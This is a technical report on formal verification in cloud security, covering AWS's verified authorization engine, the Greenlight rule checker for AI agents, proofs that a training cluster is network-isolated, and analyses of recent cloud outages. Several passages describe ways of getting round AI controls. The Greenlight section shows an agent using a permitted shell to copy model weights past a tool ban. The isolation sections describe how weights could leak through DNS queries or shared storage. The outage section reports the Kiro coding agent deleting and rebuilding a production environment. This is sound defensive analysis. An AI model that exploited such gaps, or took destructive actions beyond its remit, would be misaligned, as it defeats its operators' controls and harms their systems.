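Cedar's developers could design the language and its proofs together. The team responsible for AWS's own authorization engine had a harder starting point, a Java program that had been in use for about a decade and now handles more than a billion requests a second for over 200 services. Customers depended on its exact behaviour, including undocumented details.

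Chakarov and colleagues first considered proving the existing code correct but wrote a new engine in Dafny instead. The available tools for Java didn't handle its exceptions or changing data in memory well. The team also needed a specification that they could both run against the old engine and prove properties of, and the tools' specification language didn't support both uses.

The top level of the specification is the familiar rule that a request needs a matching allow statement and no matching deny. The difficult details are in parts such as wildcard matching. In the specification, a `*` matches either nothing or one character followed by the same choice again. This definition is easy to read, but trying every combination can take exponential time. The production version uses a loop whose time grows only with the square of the input's length, and Dafny checks a proof that both versions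 give the same answer for every pattern and text. Half of the production method's 220 lines exist only for the proof, and the compiler removes them.

The specification and proofs have 11,570 lines, the descriptions of Java's libraries 1,557, and the implementation 2,751. The team also proved 52 general properties of the specification, including that a deny always overrides an allow.

Dafny could already produce Java, but the result was slow and hard to read. So the team wrote its own compiler for a subset of Dafny, and this compiler translates each line into a similar line of Java. Engineers who knew the old engine could then review the new one without learning Dafny. The compiler has not been proved correct. The team tested it with random programs, which exposed several bugs, and ran separate checks on the Java it produced.

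The project took four years. About a third of the effort went to specification, proofs and implementation combined, another third to the compiler, and the rest to testing.

### A quadrillion comparisons

A proof that the new code matches its specification says nothing about whether the specification matches the old engine. The team tested this in several stages:

| Comparison with the old engine | Differences found |
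|---|---|
| Early specification, on generated inputs | 13 |
| Earlier versions of the new engine, on production requests | 7 |
| Final version, on 10¹⁵ production requests | 0 |
| Old engine running in the background for a month after launch | 0 |

During 2023, the new engine ran alongside the old one without affecting any decisions. The team began by comparing 0.1% of requests and gradually raised this to 100%. They found seven differences, all caused by mistakes or gaps in the specification. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, assuming nobody needed them. The old engine kept them, so the two engines occasionally reached different decisions on production requests.

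At a billion requests a second, 10¹⁵ requests is less than 12 days of traffic. If they were an independent random sample of future requests, finding no differences would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ requests would get a different decision, which still allows about one every four days. Real requests are often repetitive, so the sample may cover fewer distinct cases than its size suggests. The extra month of comparison helps, but a customer could still write an unusual policy that no previous request had tested.

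The new engine could also agree with the old one and still be wrong. If the old engine made a consistent mistake, the new one would probably reproduce it, because the project aimed to change nothing that customers relied on. The 52 proven properties provide some protection, since they describe what the team thought the engine should do.

AWS launched the new engine in early 2024 without incident. It cut the time per decision by 65% on average across services. On four busy services, it cut the time for the slowest 1% of decisions by 83%. A rewrite without proofs might also have been faster, but the team had no such version for comparison. The proofs did make aggressive optimization safer. The team kept optimizing during the background tests, and none of those changes caused a wrong decision.

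### Greenlight and the actions of AI agents

AWS now sells a related check for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It introduced the service, called Greenlight, as a preview at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, it blocks access to all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and security standards, and automated reasoning checks them for conflicts with each other. Before approving a rule, the company's team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the agent's software, so the agent can't edit them.

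Greenlight can deploy rules to AgentCore Gateway, an AWS service that sits between agents and their tools. AWS had already added Cedar policies to this gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how customers can write a rule in plain English, have the service translate it into Cedar, and check whether the result is too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

At the conference, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claimed that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and that an agent cannot break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president for AI services, was more careful in an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said the proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified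 and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

Bice's description is the better guide. Misinterpretation is most likely when a language model turns a company's documents into rules, and no proof can show that the rules match what the company meant. The rules can also leave open an indirect way to do something they forbid. For example, an agent that is forbidden to call a tool named `copy_weights` but allowed to run any shell command could use the shell to copy the weights. The default block on network destinations might still keep the copy inside the company.

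Authorization checks also can't ensure that an agent chooses the right action. In Garman's example, an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (he said 35%). Blocking forbidden calls would make some of those mistakes harmless, but a permitted action can still be wrong.

Greenlight is best understood as a product for enforcing rules. The launch coverage cites no independent evaluation, and the companies AWS named, such as Delta Air Lines, were mostly still planning to use it.

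### What an AI developer could use today

A developer that stores weights in S3 already relies on the verified AWS engine and has nothing to install. Cedar is useful for internal tools, such as a model registry or a service that launches evaluations. S3 buckets don't accept Cedar rules, but a company could put a small download service in front of the bucket. The bucket's AWS policy would let only that service read the weights, and the service would use Cedar to check whether each person or job may have a file before sending it. A company could also route its agents' tool calls through AgentCore Gateway, though it should probably wait for more evidence before relying on Greenlight to protect its weights.

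The company would still have to trust its identity data. If someone leaves the pretraining team but stays on its list, Cedar will correctly apply the rule and allow them access to the weights. Missing data can be worse. If the download service sent a record with no `cleared` attribute, the `forbid` rule would cause an error, and Cedar would ignore the rule. A safer design would put `principal.cleared` in the `permit` rule, so that an error denies access. SymCert's proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that the data fits the schema and that every object the policies mention exists.

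Agents raise the question of whose permissions they use. Garman has argued that an agent should never have more permissions than the person operating it, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that AWS also plans to give agents their own verifiable identities. Separate identities would let a company write narrower rules for an agent than for its operator.

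Some of the software beneath the proofs must also be taken on trust. For the AWS engine, this includes the team's compiler, the ordinary Java compiler and the descriptions of Java's libraries. For Cedar, it includes the Rust compiler and any production behaviour that the random tests haven't reached. Errors here are probably less likely than errors in a company's own application, which far fewer people have tested.

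The application has to call the engine on every code path that leads to the weights, describe the request accurately and enforce the decision. A programmer might add a "download all" button and forget the check, or check permission for one checkpoint and then send another. Only one function in the download service should therefore be able to read the bucket, and it should make the Cedar request itself, using the exact name of the file it is about to send.

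## Can a training cluster be proven isolated from other networks?

A solver can prove that a network's configuration allows no route between a training cluster and any network outside an approved list. AWS and Microsoft already run such checks on their clouds. But the proof holds only if switches and gateways follow their configuration. It also covers only where packets can travel, so information can still leave through a machine the cluster is allowed to use, such as a name server or a shared storage service.

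### A forbidden path through the management subnet

Suppose the training machines share a subnet, a block of addresses with common routing rules. A separate management subnet contains a jump host, which engineers log in to before they log in to a training machine. A storage endpoint leads to the service that holds the checkpoints, and a gateway connects the management subnet to the internet. The company wants nobody on the internet to be able to log in to a training machine.

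A packet arrives only if there is a route to its destination and the firewall there accepts it. SSH is the usual protocol for remote logins.

| From | To | Route | Firewall at the destination | Connection possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Training subnet | None | Accepts SSH from the management subnet | No |
| Internet | Management subnet | Through the gateway | Accepts SSH from any address | Yes |
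| Management subnet | Training subnet | Local | Accepts SSH from the management subnet | Yes |
| Training subnet | Storage endpoint | Direct | Accepts web traffic from the training subnet | Yes |
| Training subnet | Internet | None | Not relevant | No |

A reachability tool translates these routes and firewall rules into logical constraints on an unknown packet. The packet's protocol, addresses and ports take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. The tool uses a solver, rather than test packets, to search for values that would let a packet travel from the internet to the training subnet. The solver finds none because there is no route.

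The result is correct, but an outsider can still get in. They can log in to the jump host and from there to a training machine, if they have or can guess the credentials. No single packet makes the whole journey, because the jump host receives one connection and opens another. To find this path, the tool needs a rule about chains of logins:

```
canTunnel(a, b)  if  canSsh(a, b)
canTunnel(a, b)  if  canTunnel(a, c) and canTunnel(c, b)
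```

Let a be the internet, c the jump host and b a training machine. The table gives both links, and the tool reports the path from the internet through the gateway and the jump host to the training machine. An SSH session carries data both ways, so an intruder could also use it to copy the weights out.

The company can fix this by making the jump host accept SSH only from its office, say the 256 addresses in 203.0.113.0/24. The engineer then searches for a path that starts at any other internet address. Such a path would have to go through the jump host first, because the internet has no route to anything else here. The jump host rejects connections from those addresses, so no such path exists. The proof doesn't rule out an attack by an intruder who has taken over a computer in the office.

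Configuration errors do break isolation at AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left test machines with internet access they weren't supposed to have. A reachability check can catch this kind of error if someone has specified which connections the environment may have.

### Tiros at AWS

The login rule above comes from Tiros, the AWS reachability tool that Backes, Bayless and colleagues describe in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*. Tiros combines a general description of how AWS's network components behave with a snapshot of one customer's network and a query. The general description has more than 240 rules in one version.

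AWS maintains separate translations for different solvers. Soufflé uses Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules like the two above, and derives new facts until no more follow. MonoSAT, an SMT solver, treats the network as a graph whose links open or close depending on the packet. For example, the link from a machine's network interface to its subnet is open only if the packet's source address belongs to that interface. MonoSAT then searches for a packet for which every link along some path is open. A third translation, for the theorem prover Vampire, didn't scale well.

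Backes and colleagues timed both working solvers on 10,000 randomly selected network snapshots from December 2018:

| Solver | Fastest | Median | 90th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSAT | 0.8 s | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Soufflé | 4.1 s | 5.1 s | 5.5 s | 45.1 s |

Soufflé could usually handle larger artificial networks of 10,000 machines but never those of 100,000, while MonoSAT handled most of the networks of 100,000. MonoSAT took almost an hour on one network of 10,000 machines that Soufflé solved in 81 seconds, because the network had a vast number of distinct paths and MonoSAT needed a separate solver call for each.

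At eight GPUs per server, Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs would have about 12,500 servers, enough that the choice of solver could matter. But most of those servers probably have identical routes and firewall rules, so an engineer could use one server in the model to represent all the identical ones. That should make the check much easier than modeling each server separately.

AWS built Tiros into Amazon Inspector, a security service that used it for six checks of customers' networks. AWS also uses Tiros to produce some of the evidence for audits under the payment-card industry's security standard. The closest precedent for an isolated training cluster is a project by the hedge fund Bridgewater, which worked with AWS to check new network designs before deployment and prove that they had no paths for moving data out. Backes and colleagues don't report how many errors Tiros has found in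 any of these uses.

AWS later built VPC Reachability Analyzer on the same model, according to *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths*. A customer picks a source and a destination, and the service shows either a path between them or the component that blocks it. This helps find out why a connection fails, but one query doesn't prove that a whole cluster is isolated. In the example above, a query from the internet gateway to a training machine would report a blocked path even before the repair. The engineer would have to test each link separately and put the chain together.

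According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the service doesn't support firewall rules based on lists of domain names. A training cluster might well use such a list to let machines download software from a few approved sites. The service also leaves Gateway Load Balancers and the machines behind them out of the paths it reports, so customers have to check those connections separately.

### SecGuru and RCDC at Microsoft

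Microsoft's SecGuru checks access control lists, the ordered lists of firewall rules on a router. Bjørner and Jayaraman (2016) explain in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* that the first matching rule decides what happens to a packet. In their example, one rule permits all traffic to a block of 4,096 addresses, and a later rule denies traffic to port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. Port 445 therefore stays open for that block. This may be intentional, but it is easy to miss in a list of 3,000 rules.

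SecGuru checks the list against a contract, which is a requirement such as "customers' machines can't reach the SSH ports of management devices". It does this with the solver Z3, much as Zelkova compares two access policies. If many packets break the contract, SecGuru groups them into address ranges so an engineer can understand the whole error.

SecGuru replaced manual reviews of proposed changes to these lists. By the time of the 2016 paper, it was running more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking 150 to 600 milliseconds. It raised about one alert a day, or roughly one for every 1,300 checks. A typical alert identified three to five wrong address ranges, together covering about 16,000 addresses. The team also used SecGuru to shorten an old list from about 3,000 rules to 1,000 without causing an outage. Bjørner and Jayaraman say engineers could act on every alert directly, but they don't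 say how many of the errors would have caused harm.

A related tool, RCDC, checks routing tables. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes how it replaces one large question about the network with many small ones about whether each device meets its contract, a rule for where it sends traffic. Azure's routers form layers, with a switch for each rack at the bottom. One contract requires a rack switch to send traffic for another cluster to a router in the layer above, and similar contracts apply further up. If every device meets its contract, packets go up only as far as they need to and then come down, without looping.

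RCDC can check all devices in parallel and doesn't need a consistent picture of the whole network. Microsoft's routing checks can also find errors before they cause trouble. For example, if several routers back each other up and only one is configured correctly, nobody may notice the errors in the others until that one fails.

RCDC now covers all of Microsoft's data centres and makes over 5 billion Z3 queries a day, according to Microsoft's *Network verification*. *Switch as a Verifier* (2022) proposes running such checks on the switches and reports that one set takes on the order of 100 milliseconds.

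According to *Switch as a Verifier*, RCDC can verify only that all the shortest paths are available. That doesn't prove isolation, which requires showing that no unwanted paths exist. SecGuru's contracts suit that purpose better, although each covers only one access list. Microsoft also lists VNetVerifier, a reachability tool for virtual networks that sounds like the company's closest equivalent to Tiros.

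### Does the switch do what its table says?

All these proofs start from configurations or routing tables. In a presentation on AWS's network, Dale (2025) praises Batfish, an open-source analyser, for finding errors in routing policies and access lists, but warns that it doesn't test the actual implementation. Google's SwitchV tests the implementation of individual switches.

*SwitchV* (Dak Albab, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's engineers model each type of switch in P4, a language for specifying how switches process packets. The SwitchV tool then generates two kinds of tests. The first sends the switch's control software a mix of valid and deliberately invalid requests to change its tables, and checks the responses. The second sends packets to both the real switch and a simulator running the model, and compares what each does with them.

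A solver chooses packets that together test every reachable table entry. Suppose one entry covers all addresses that begin with 10, and a higher-priority entry covers those that begin with 10.0. To test the broader entry, the solver has to choose an address outside the narrower one, such as 10.1.0.0.

Google used SwitchV on two switch systems during development and found 154 bugs, 122 in one and 32 in the other. Eighteen of these were errors in the P4 models. One of the other bugs, which a proof based on the configuration would miss, reversed the bytes of the destination address when the switch wrapped a packet inside another packet. A private address such as 10.0.1.5 would become 5.1.0.10, which belongs to the public internet.

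Some of the 154 bugs could have been found without SwitchV. Dak Albab and colleagues estimate that a simple set of hand-written tests would have caught about half of the bugs in the first system. It would have missed 25 of the 32 in the second, which its manufacturer had already been testing. For a switch with 1,314 table entries, SwitchV took 18 minutes to generate the packets and about a minute to run them. When the model and entries haven't changed, it can reuse the packets and skip most of the 18 minutes.

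*P4 Based Automated Reasoning for the Networking Masses* (2024) reports that Google has continued to use this approach, applying it to every type of data-centre switch deployment since 2020. It reports more than 200 bugs found and fewer than five that escaped, though the second count can include only bugs that someone later noticed. *Automated Switch Validation with Path-Complete Testing at Scale* (Nagy and Kheradmand, 2025) presents the more demanding goal of covering whole paths through the tables. Three tables with 100 entries each have 300 entries in total but a million possible paths.

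SwitchV checks a switch's forwarding and control interface. It isn't designed to find security flaws, and it doesn't test management settings such as certificates. An intruder who took over a switch could still change where it sends packets.

### Accelerator networks and temporary clusters

Applying these tools to training clusters is mostly an inference from how they work. The network between accelerators may have its own rules. InfiniBand, for example, divides machines into partitions. Each packet carries a partition key, and two machines can communicate only if they share a partition and at least one of them is a full member. This is easy to express in logic:

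```
canTalk(a, b)  if  samePartition(a, b) and (full(a) or full(b))
```

A tool that reads only internet routes and firewall rules would miss a connection through the accelerator network. A machine attached to both networks could link them, so the engineer has to put both in one model. Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* combines networks in a similar way, tracing traffic between AWS and a physical network, but it doesn't include an accelerator network. The harder part is getting an accurate list of the accelerator network's partitions and showing that the hardware enforces them.

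Some clusters exist for only one job, so a daily check could come too late. Tiros's running times suggest that a company could check each new cluster before giving it access to the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends verifying the configuration before every cyber evaluation. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This default makes isolation easier to prove, because each outbound connection needs an explicit exception.

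Rules can also change while a tool is reading them. Suppose the jump host accepts logins from the internet, but the training subnet doesn't accept logins from the jump host. An administrator reverses both settings, opening the training subnet before closing the jump host to the internet. Between the two changes, there is a path from the internet to the training machines. If the tool reads the training subnet's rule before the change and the jump host's rule after it, it records both as closed and misses the path. Closing the jump host first avoids creating the path, but the tool can then report one that never existed.

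A company can avoid this by checking each change against a model before applying it. Current tools are fast enough to make this practical. Early tools needed hundreds of milliseconds or more to process a rule update, while APKeep needs tens of microseconds, according to *Flash Fast, Consistent Data Plane Verification for Large Scale Network Settings*.

Microsoft's use of separate contracts for each device could also help. In the four-part example, one contract would allow connections to the jump host only from office addresses, and another would allow logins to the training subnet only from the jump host. If both hold at all times, the order in which the tool reads the rules doesn't matter. The company would still need to check the actual devices afterwards, because a change can fail halfway through. Dale describes how AWS validates the intended configuration, then verifies what it has applied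 and can roll it back.

### Packets and information

"No packet path" means that no packet can travel from the cluster to an outside network. "No information path" is a much stronger claim, that nothing the cluster does can affect what someone outside observes. Data can get out without a packet path if a machine in between receives it in one packet and passes it on in another.

Training machines, for example, may need a name server to turn names into addresses. If that server has no record of a name, it may query another server on the internet. An intruder could encode stolen data in the names, such as `part-of-a-secret.example.com`, and read them on a server they control. If each request carried 150 bytes, copying the 758 GB of weights that the K2 Team reports for its largest model would take about 5 billion requests. At 1,000 a second, that would take 58 days and someone would probably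 notice, but a password would fit in a single request.

Shared storage is a greater risk because it can carry large files quickly. In the four-part example, the training machines write checkpoints to storage, and an evaluation machine with internet access might read them. The network tool correctly finds no packet path from the training subnet to the internet, but the weights could still get there through storage and the evaluation machine. Also, an AWS endpoint for S3 doesn't by default restrict which accounts' buckets a machine can use, so an intruder with the right credentials could write the weights to their own bucket. The company should restrict the endpoint to its own buckets.

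An engineer can add rules for such cases:

```
canPass(a, b)  if  canConnect(a, b)
canPass(a, c)  if  canPass(a, b) and relays(b) and canPass(b, c)
canPass(a, c)  if  canWrite(a, store) and canRead(c, store)
```

Solver analysis of access policies would show who can read and write. A route table doesn't show whether a machine forwards what it receives, so an engineer would have to list the relays by hand or cautiously assume that every machine is one. If the tool still found no path under that assumption, that would be strong evidence of isolation, at least for the channels in the model. The model would not cover a person who carries a disk between networks, or a program that signals through the timing of its permitted requests.

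Most training clusters would fail that cautious check, because people need to use what the cluster produces. Even the sealed evaluation environments that Anthropic recommends keep one connection, to the model's API. A more realistic goal is to prove that every path out passes through one of a few approved relays, and to control what each relay can send. For example, the name server could answer only for internal names, and a separate service could release checkpoints after someone approves them.

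## Why do clouds that use formal methods still have large outages?

Three large cloud outages in 2025 began in software that distributes configuration automatically. AWS had no formal model of the part that failed, and the published accounts of Google's and Microsoft's outages don't mention one. The outages lasted for hours because recovery was slow or overloaded other systems. Ordinary models of safety and liveness represent both of these problems poorly. Wider use of formal methods would probably have prevented some of the triggers, but it would have helped less with the overload.

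### The plan that DynamoDB deleted

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The Planner regularly writes a new plan for dividing traffic among the load balancers. Three independent copies of the Enactor install the plans, and each copy then deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed.

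On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors got in each other's way. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than the active plan, but then has to retry several times before it can install it.
2. The Planner writes many more plans. Enactor B installs plan 145 and starts deleting old ones.
3. A finally installs plan 110 over plan 145, relying on its out-of-date check.
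4. B deletes plan 110 because it is so old, and DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any address.

This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order of events, and it closely resembles the stalled coordinator in the training example.

A newer plan would normally have repaired the record quickly, but a second defect prevented this. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described the defect in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as a machine transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each installation also updates a rollback record, which points to the previously active plan. That plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle a missing plan, so every later installation failed. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and many of their tools didn't work because they relied on the Enactor.

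Customers couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB in the region for almost three hours. Other AWS services took much longer to recover, and the whole event lasted 14 and a half hours. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide, had a fix for the race condition by 22 October, and installed it in every region by 28 October.

### Models built afterwards

AWS had models of other parts of DynamoDB, but not of the part with the race condition that caused the outage. Younas (2025), who was outside AWS, soon reproduced the race with a small model in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. He modelled one Planner and two Enactors in the Spin model checker, which found the error after storing 23,201 states.

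Younas acknowledges that hindsight guided this model. His first invariant required DNS to keep working after an older plan replaces a newer one, which comes close to describing the outage. His second prohibited deleting the active plan. An engineer could plausibly have written the second before the outage, but Younas took it from a sentence in AWS's report.

A second model is better evidence of how much hindsight mattered. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a post on Murat Demirbas's blog, uses ChatGPT's TLA+ translation of Younas's model. The translation treated an Enactor's work as one indivisible step, which hid the race. Demirbas knew there was a race, so he split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, and the error reappeared. An engineer working before the outage could easily have accepted the first result. Felipe (2025) suggested on the TLA+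 mailing list that nobody saw a problem with checking and updating the records in separate steps because it had worked for so long.

After the outage, AWS's DynamoDB team used Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to help build a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments. According to Craig Howard, the model showed that the original design was correct. The code had gradually drifted from it, so a model written at the beginning "wouldn't necessarily have helped". The team then had Amazon Q compare the model with the production code. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race condition.

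The outsiders' models contain the error because they are based on the incident report, which describes what the code did. To find the race condition beforehand, AWS would have had to keep a model up to date with the code, or run the code under a simulator that could delay one Enactor for a long time. Craig Howard says a unit test might run a million times without producing the sequence that causes the failure.

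Younas fixed his model by making the problematic steps indivisible. In the real system, an Enactor could compare plan numbers in the same DNS transaction as the update. This check might block operators who want to return to an older plan, but they could reissue that plan under a new number.

### A blank field at Google

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks requests against policies and quotas. Google had released new quota-checking code one region at a time. But the faulty code never ran during the release, because only a certain policy change could trigger it (passages quoted in Willison, 2025).

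At about 10:45 am Pacific time, such a policy entered the database with some fields unintentionally blank, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again. According to Google's report, reprinted by Ventrata, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and prepared a switch that would turn off the faulty path. Most regions were stable within two hours, but ilert says retries delayed recovery in one large region. Pingoru lists the incident as open for 7 hours and 27 minutes.

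A typical protocol model would have missed this bug because it would represent every policy as complete. A property-based test that left fields blank would probably have found it almost immediately. Cloudflare made a related mistake in February 2026, when a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

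A small model could have exposed a different weakness at Google, where code spread gradually but policies spread everywhere at once. Suppose the invariant is that new code first runs in only one region. The model violates this invariant when the code reaches every region without running and a policy then triggers the code in all of them. Google drew a similar lesson, saying that a feature flag, which turns on new code gradually, would have exposed the problem in staging, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

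### A delayed crash at Azure Front Door

Azure Front Door directs internet traffic to Microsoft's own services and those of its customers. Its outage on 29 October 2025 lasted from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC, according to The Federal's *Microsoft Azure cloud services restored after major outage; here’s what happened*. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that configuration changes passed through two versions of the control plane, the software that manages the service, and produced data that the servers couldn't process safely. The servers accepted the data and passed their health checks. The system then recorded the new configuration as "last known good", the version it would return to in an emergency. A background clean-up task crashed the servers only after this.

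Each crash stopped a critical process, which then took about 4.5 hours to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations. As servers dropped out, the remaining ones also received uneven shares of the traffic.

A model of this failure needs only four steps: accept the configuration, pass the health check, record the configuration as good, and crash. This sequence would violate the invariant that the last known good configuration never crashes a server. But the modeller would first have to allow a crash after a successful health check, and an engineer who thought of that might have fixed the problem without a model. Nobody seems to have published a model of either this outage or Google's.

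Microsoft now makes servers finish processing a configuration before they report success, and it has lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45. It planned two more safeguards for early 2026. One is an isolated process on each server that tries every configuration first. The other is a set of automated tests that generate invalid or unexpected configurations, an approach close to property-based testing.

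### When an outage outlives its cause

In a metastable failure, a brief problem pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the problem ends. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important contributors to cloud unavailability.

Retries can easily cause a large outage. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. Clients give up on a request after one second and retry at most twice. The service handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect which ones the clients have abandoned.

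If the service stalls for half a second, 450 requests build up. Clients still get their answers in time, and the spare capacity of 100 requests a second clears the backlog in 4.5 seconds. A two-second stall ends differently:

| Seconds since the stall began | New requests | Retries | Handled | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 1–2 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 2,700 |
| 2–3 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 |
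| 3–4 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 6,100 |

From then on, 2,700 attempts arrive every second, and the client has already given up on every attempt the service reaches. The stall is over, but the service still runs at full capacity without doing any useful work.

A small cut in load doesn't help, because with three attempts per request, the backlog shrinks only if new requests fall below about 333 a second. If engineers turn off retries after a minute, the backlog is about 101,000, and the service takes another 17 minutes to start answering requests in time. They can restore service faster by discarding the backlog and limiting new work at the same time.

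EC2, AWS's virtual-machine service, uses a program to manage its physical servers. The program needs a current lease on a server before it can start new virtual machines there. Many leases expired during the DynamoDB outage. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew them all, but this took so long that the attempts timed out and created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Almost two hours after DynamoDB recovered, engineers limited incoming work and restarted the program's machines, which emptied its work queues.

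A similar failure affected AI infrastructure on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports almost six hours of intermittent failures in the Azure OpenAI Service in Sweden. A deployment at a busy time had cleared some caches, and traffic to a backend service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Instances of that service ran out of network connections. A health check restarted any instance that couldn't reach the database, which left fewer instances to handle the retries. Adding instances and memory didn't help. The service recovered after engineers removed the database from the health check, before they had found the source of the extra traffic.

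### Why safety and liveness miss it

No single state in the retry example is clearly wrong. An invariant could limit the queue's length, but a limit strict enough to prevent the collapse might also forbid a harmless burst of traffic.

A typical TLA+ model has no clock, so it doesn't represent the difference between 900 and 1,100 requests a second. A liveness property could require that every client eventually gets an answer, but if the model assumes that the load eventually falls, the property may hold even though customers would wait for hours. Engineers need to know how long a stall the system can withstand and how quickly it recovers.

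For such questions, AWS increasingly uses discrete-event simulation. The simulator keeps a list of future events, such as arrivals and timeouts. It takes the earliest one, updates the simulated system and adds any events that follow from it. Running the retry example with stalls of different lengths would show how long a stall can last before the service stops recovering by itself. Brooker and Desai say that AWS also reuses TLA+ and P models for simulation, and that adding probabilities to a model checker lets it estimate how response times vary. They describe current tools as immature and this kind of modelling as expensive.

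A simulation also depends on accurate measurements. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). A defect made the servers that carry its network traffic freeze under certain loads. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft had mostly tested machines with fewer.

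The defect caused no visible problems for more than three months. Then traffic from Microsoft Teams moved to the same servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. As servers froze, their traffic moved to others and overloaded them. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. A simulation based on measurements from the older machines could have wrongly predicted that the service would cope. Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and to partition the servers' capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

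### Outages blamed on AI

In December 2025, an AWS service failed after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon says the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region, and blames a misconfigured role rather than AI.

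In both accounts, permissions were too broad. A policy solver could have determined in advance which people and agents were allowed to delete the environment, but not what Kiro would do with that permission. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

AI may also contribute to outages indirectly, by finding more vulnerabilities for companies to patch. After several organisations had outages in November 2026, the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that companies were patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) links this to AI models that have found thousands of vulnerabilities. The explanation is plausible in general but fits Microsoft's outage poorly. According to *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (El Cronista,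 2026), Microsoft had released the faulty change gradually over several weeks, months before the failure, and ruled out AI tools as a cause.

### Missing models or the wrong kind of tool?

One reading of these outages is that formal methods work but nobody had applied them to the automation that failed. The triggers support this reading, since the DynamoDB race involved three small programs and Google's crash took only one incomplete policy. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that mishandled nonfatal errors had triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the systems it tested. Google's blank fields and DynamoDB's missing rollback plan fit that pattern. AWS also used a formal model to gain confidence in its fix.

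The other explanation is that clouds are too large for these methods to cover. An engineer can model a DNS updater, but predicting the outage would also have meant foreseeing that the updater's failure would let EC2's leases expire and that renewing them would overload another system. Microsoft's November outage resulted from a combination of a defect, a shift in traffic, missing capacity and a failed barrier between groups of servers. Some causes are physical. According to Haranas, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

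The published record can't show how many outages formal methods prevent. A prevented outage produces no incident report, and AWS promises public reports only for events with broad and significant impact. No provider seems to have published a comparison of failures in modelled and unmodelled components.

On the available evidence, the first reading explains the triggers better, and the second explains why the outages lasted so long. But the first reading needs a qualification, because AWS implemented a correct design incorrectly. A model written once and never revisited might have given the DynamoDB team false confidence. There is a stronger case for checks that run whenever the code changes, as ShardStore's do.

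### Recovery automation in AI clusters

A training orchestrator automates recovery in a similar way, so it could fail in similar ways, though this is an inference from the cloud cases.

Clean-up jobs are a good place to start modeling, because they can turn an out-of-date record into missing data, as in the stalled coordinator example. The model should also include what happens after the error, since at DynamoDB the inability to install another plan did as much damage as the original deletion.

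Health checks need similar attention. The check in Sweden was too strict, but another Azure check was too lenient the next day. Microsoft says that during a software update, some network gateways reported that they were healthy before they had restored their routes. The update then moved on to their backups, and some customers lost their connections. A small model could catch this error by checking the invariant that at least one gateway in each pair always has its routes. In a training cluster, a health check that depends on checkpoint storage could restart thousands of working machines when the storage is slow.

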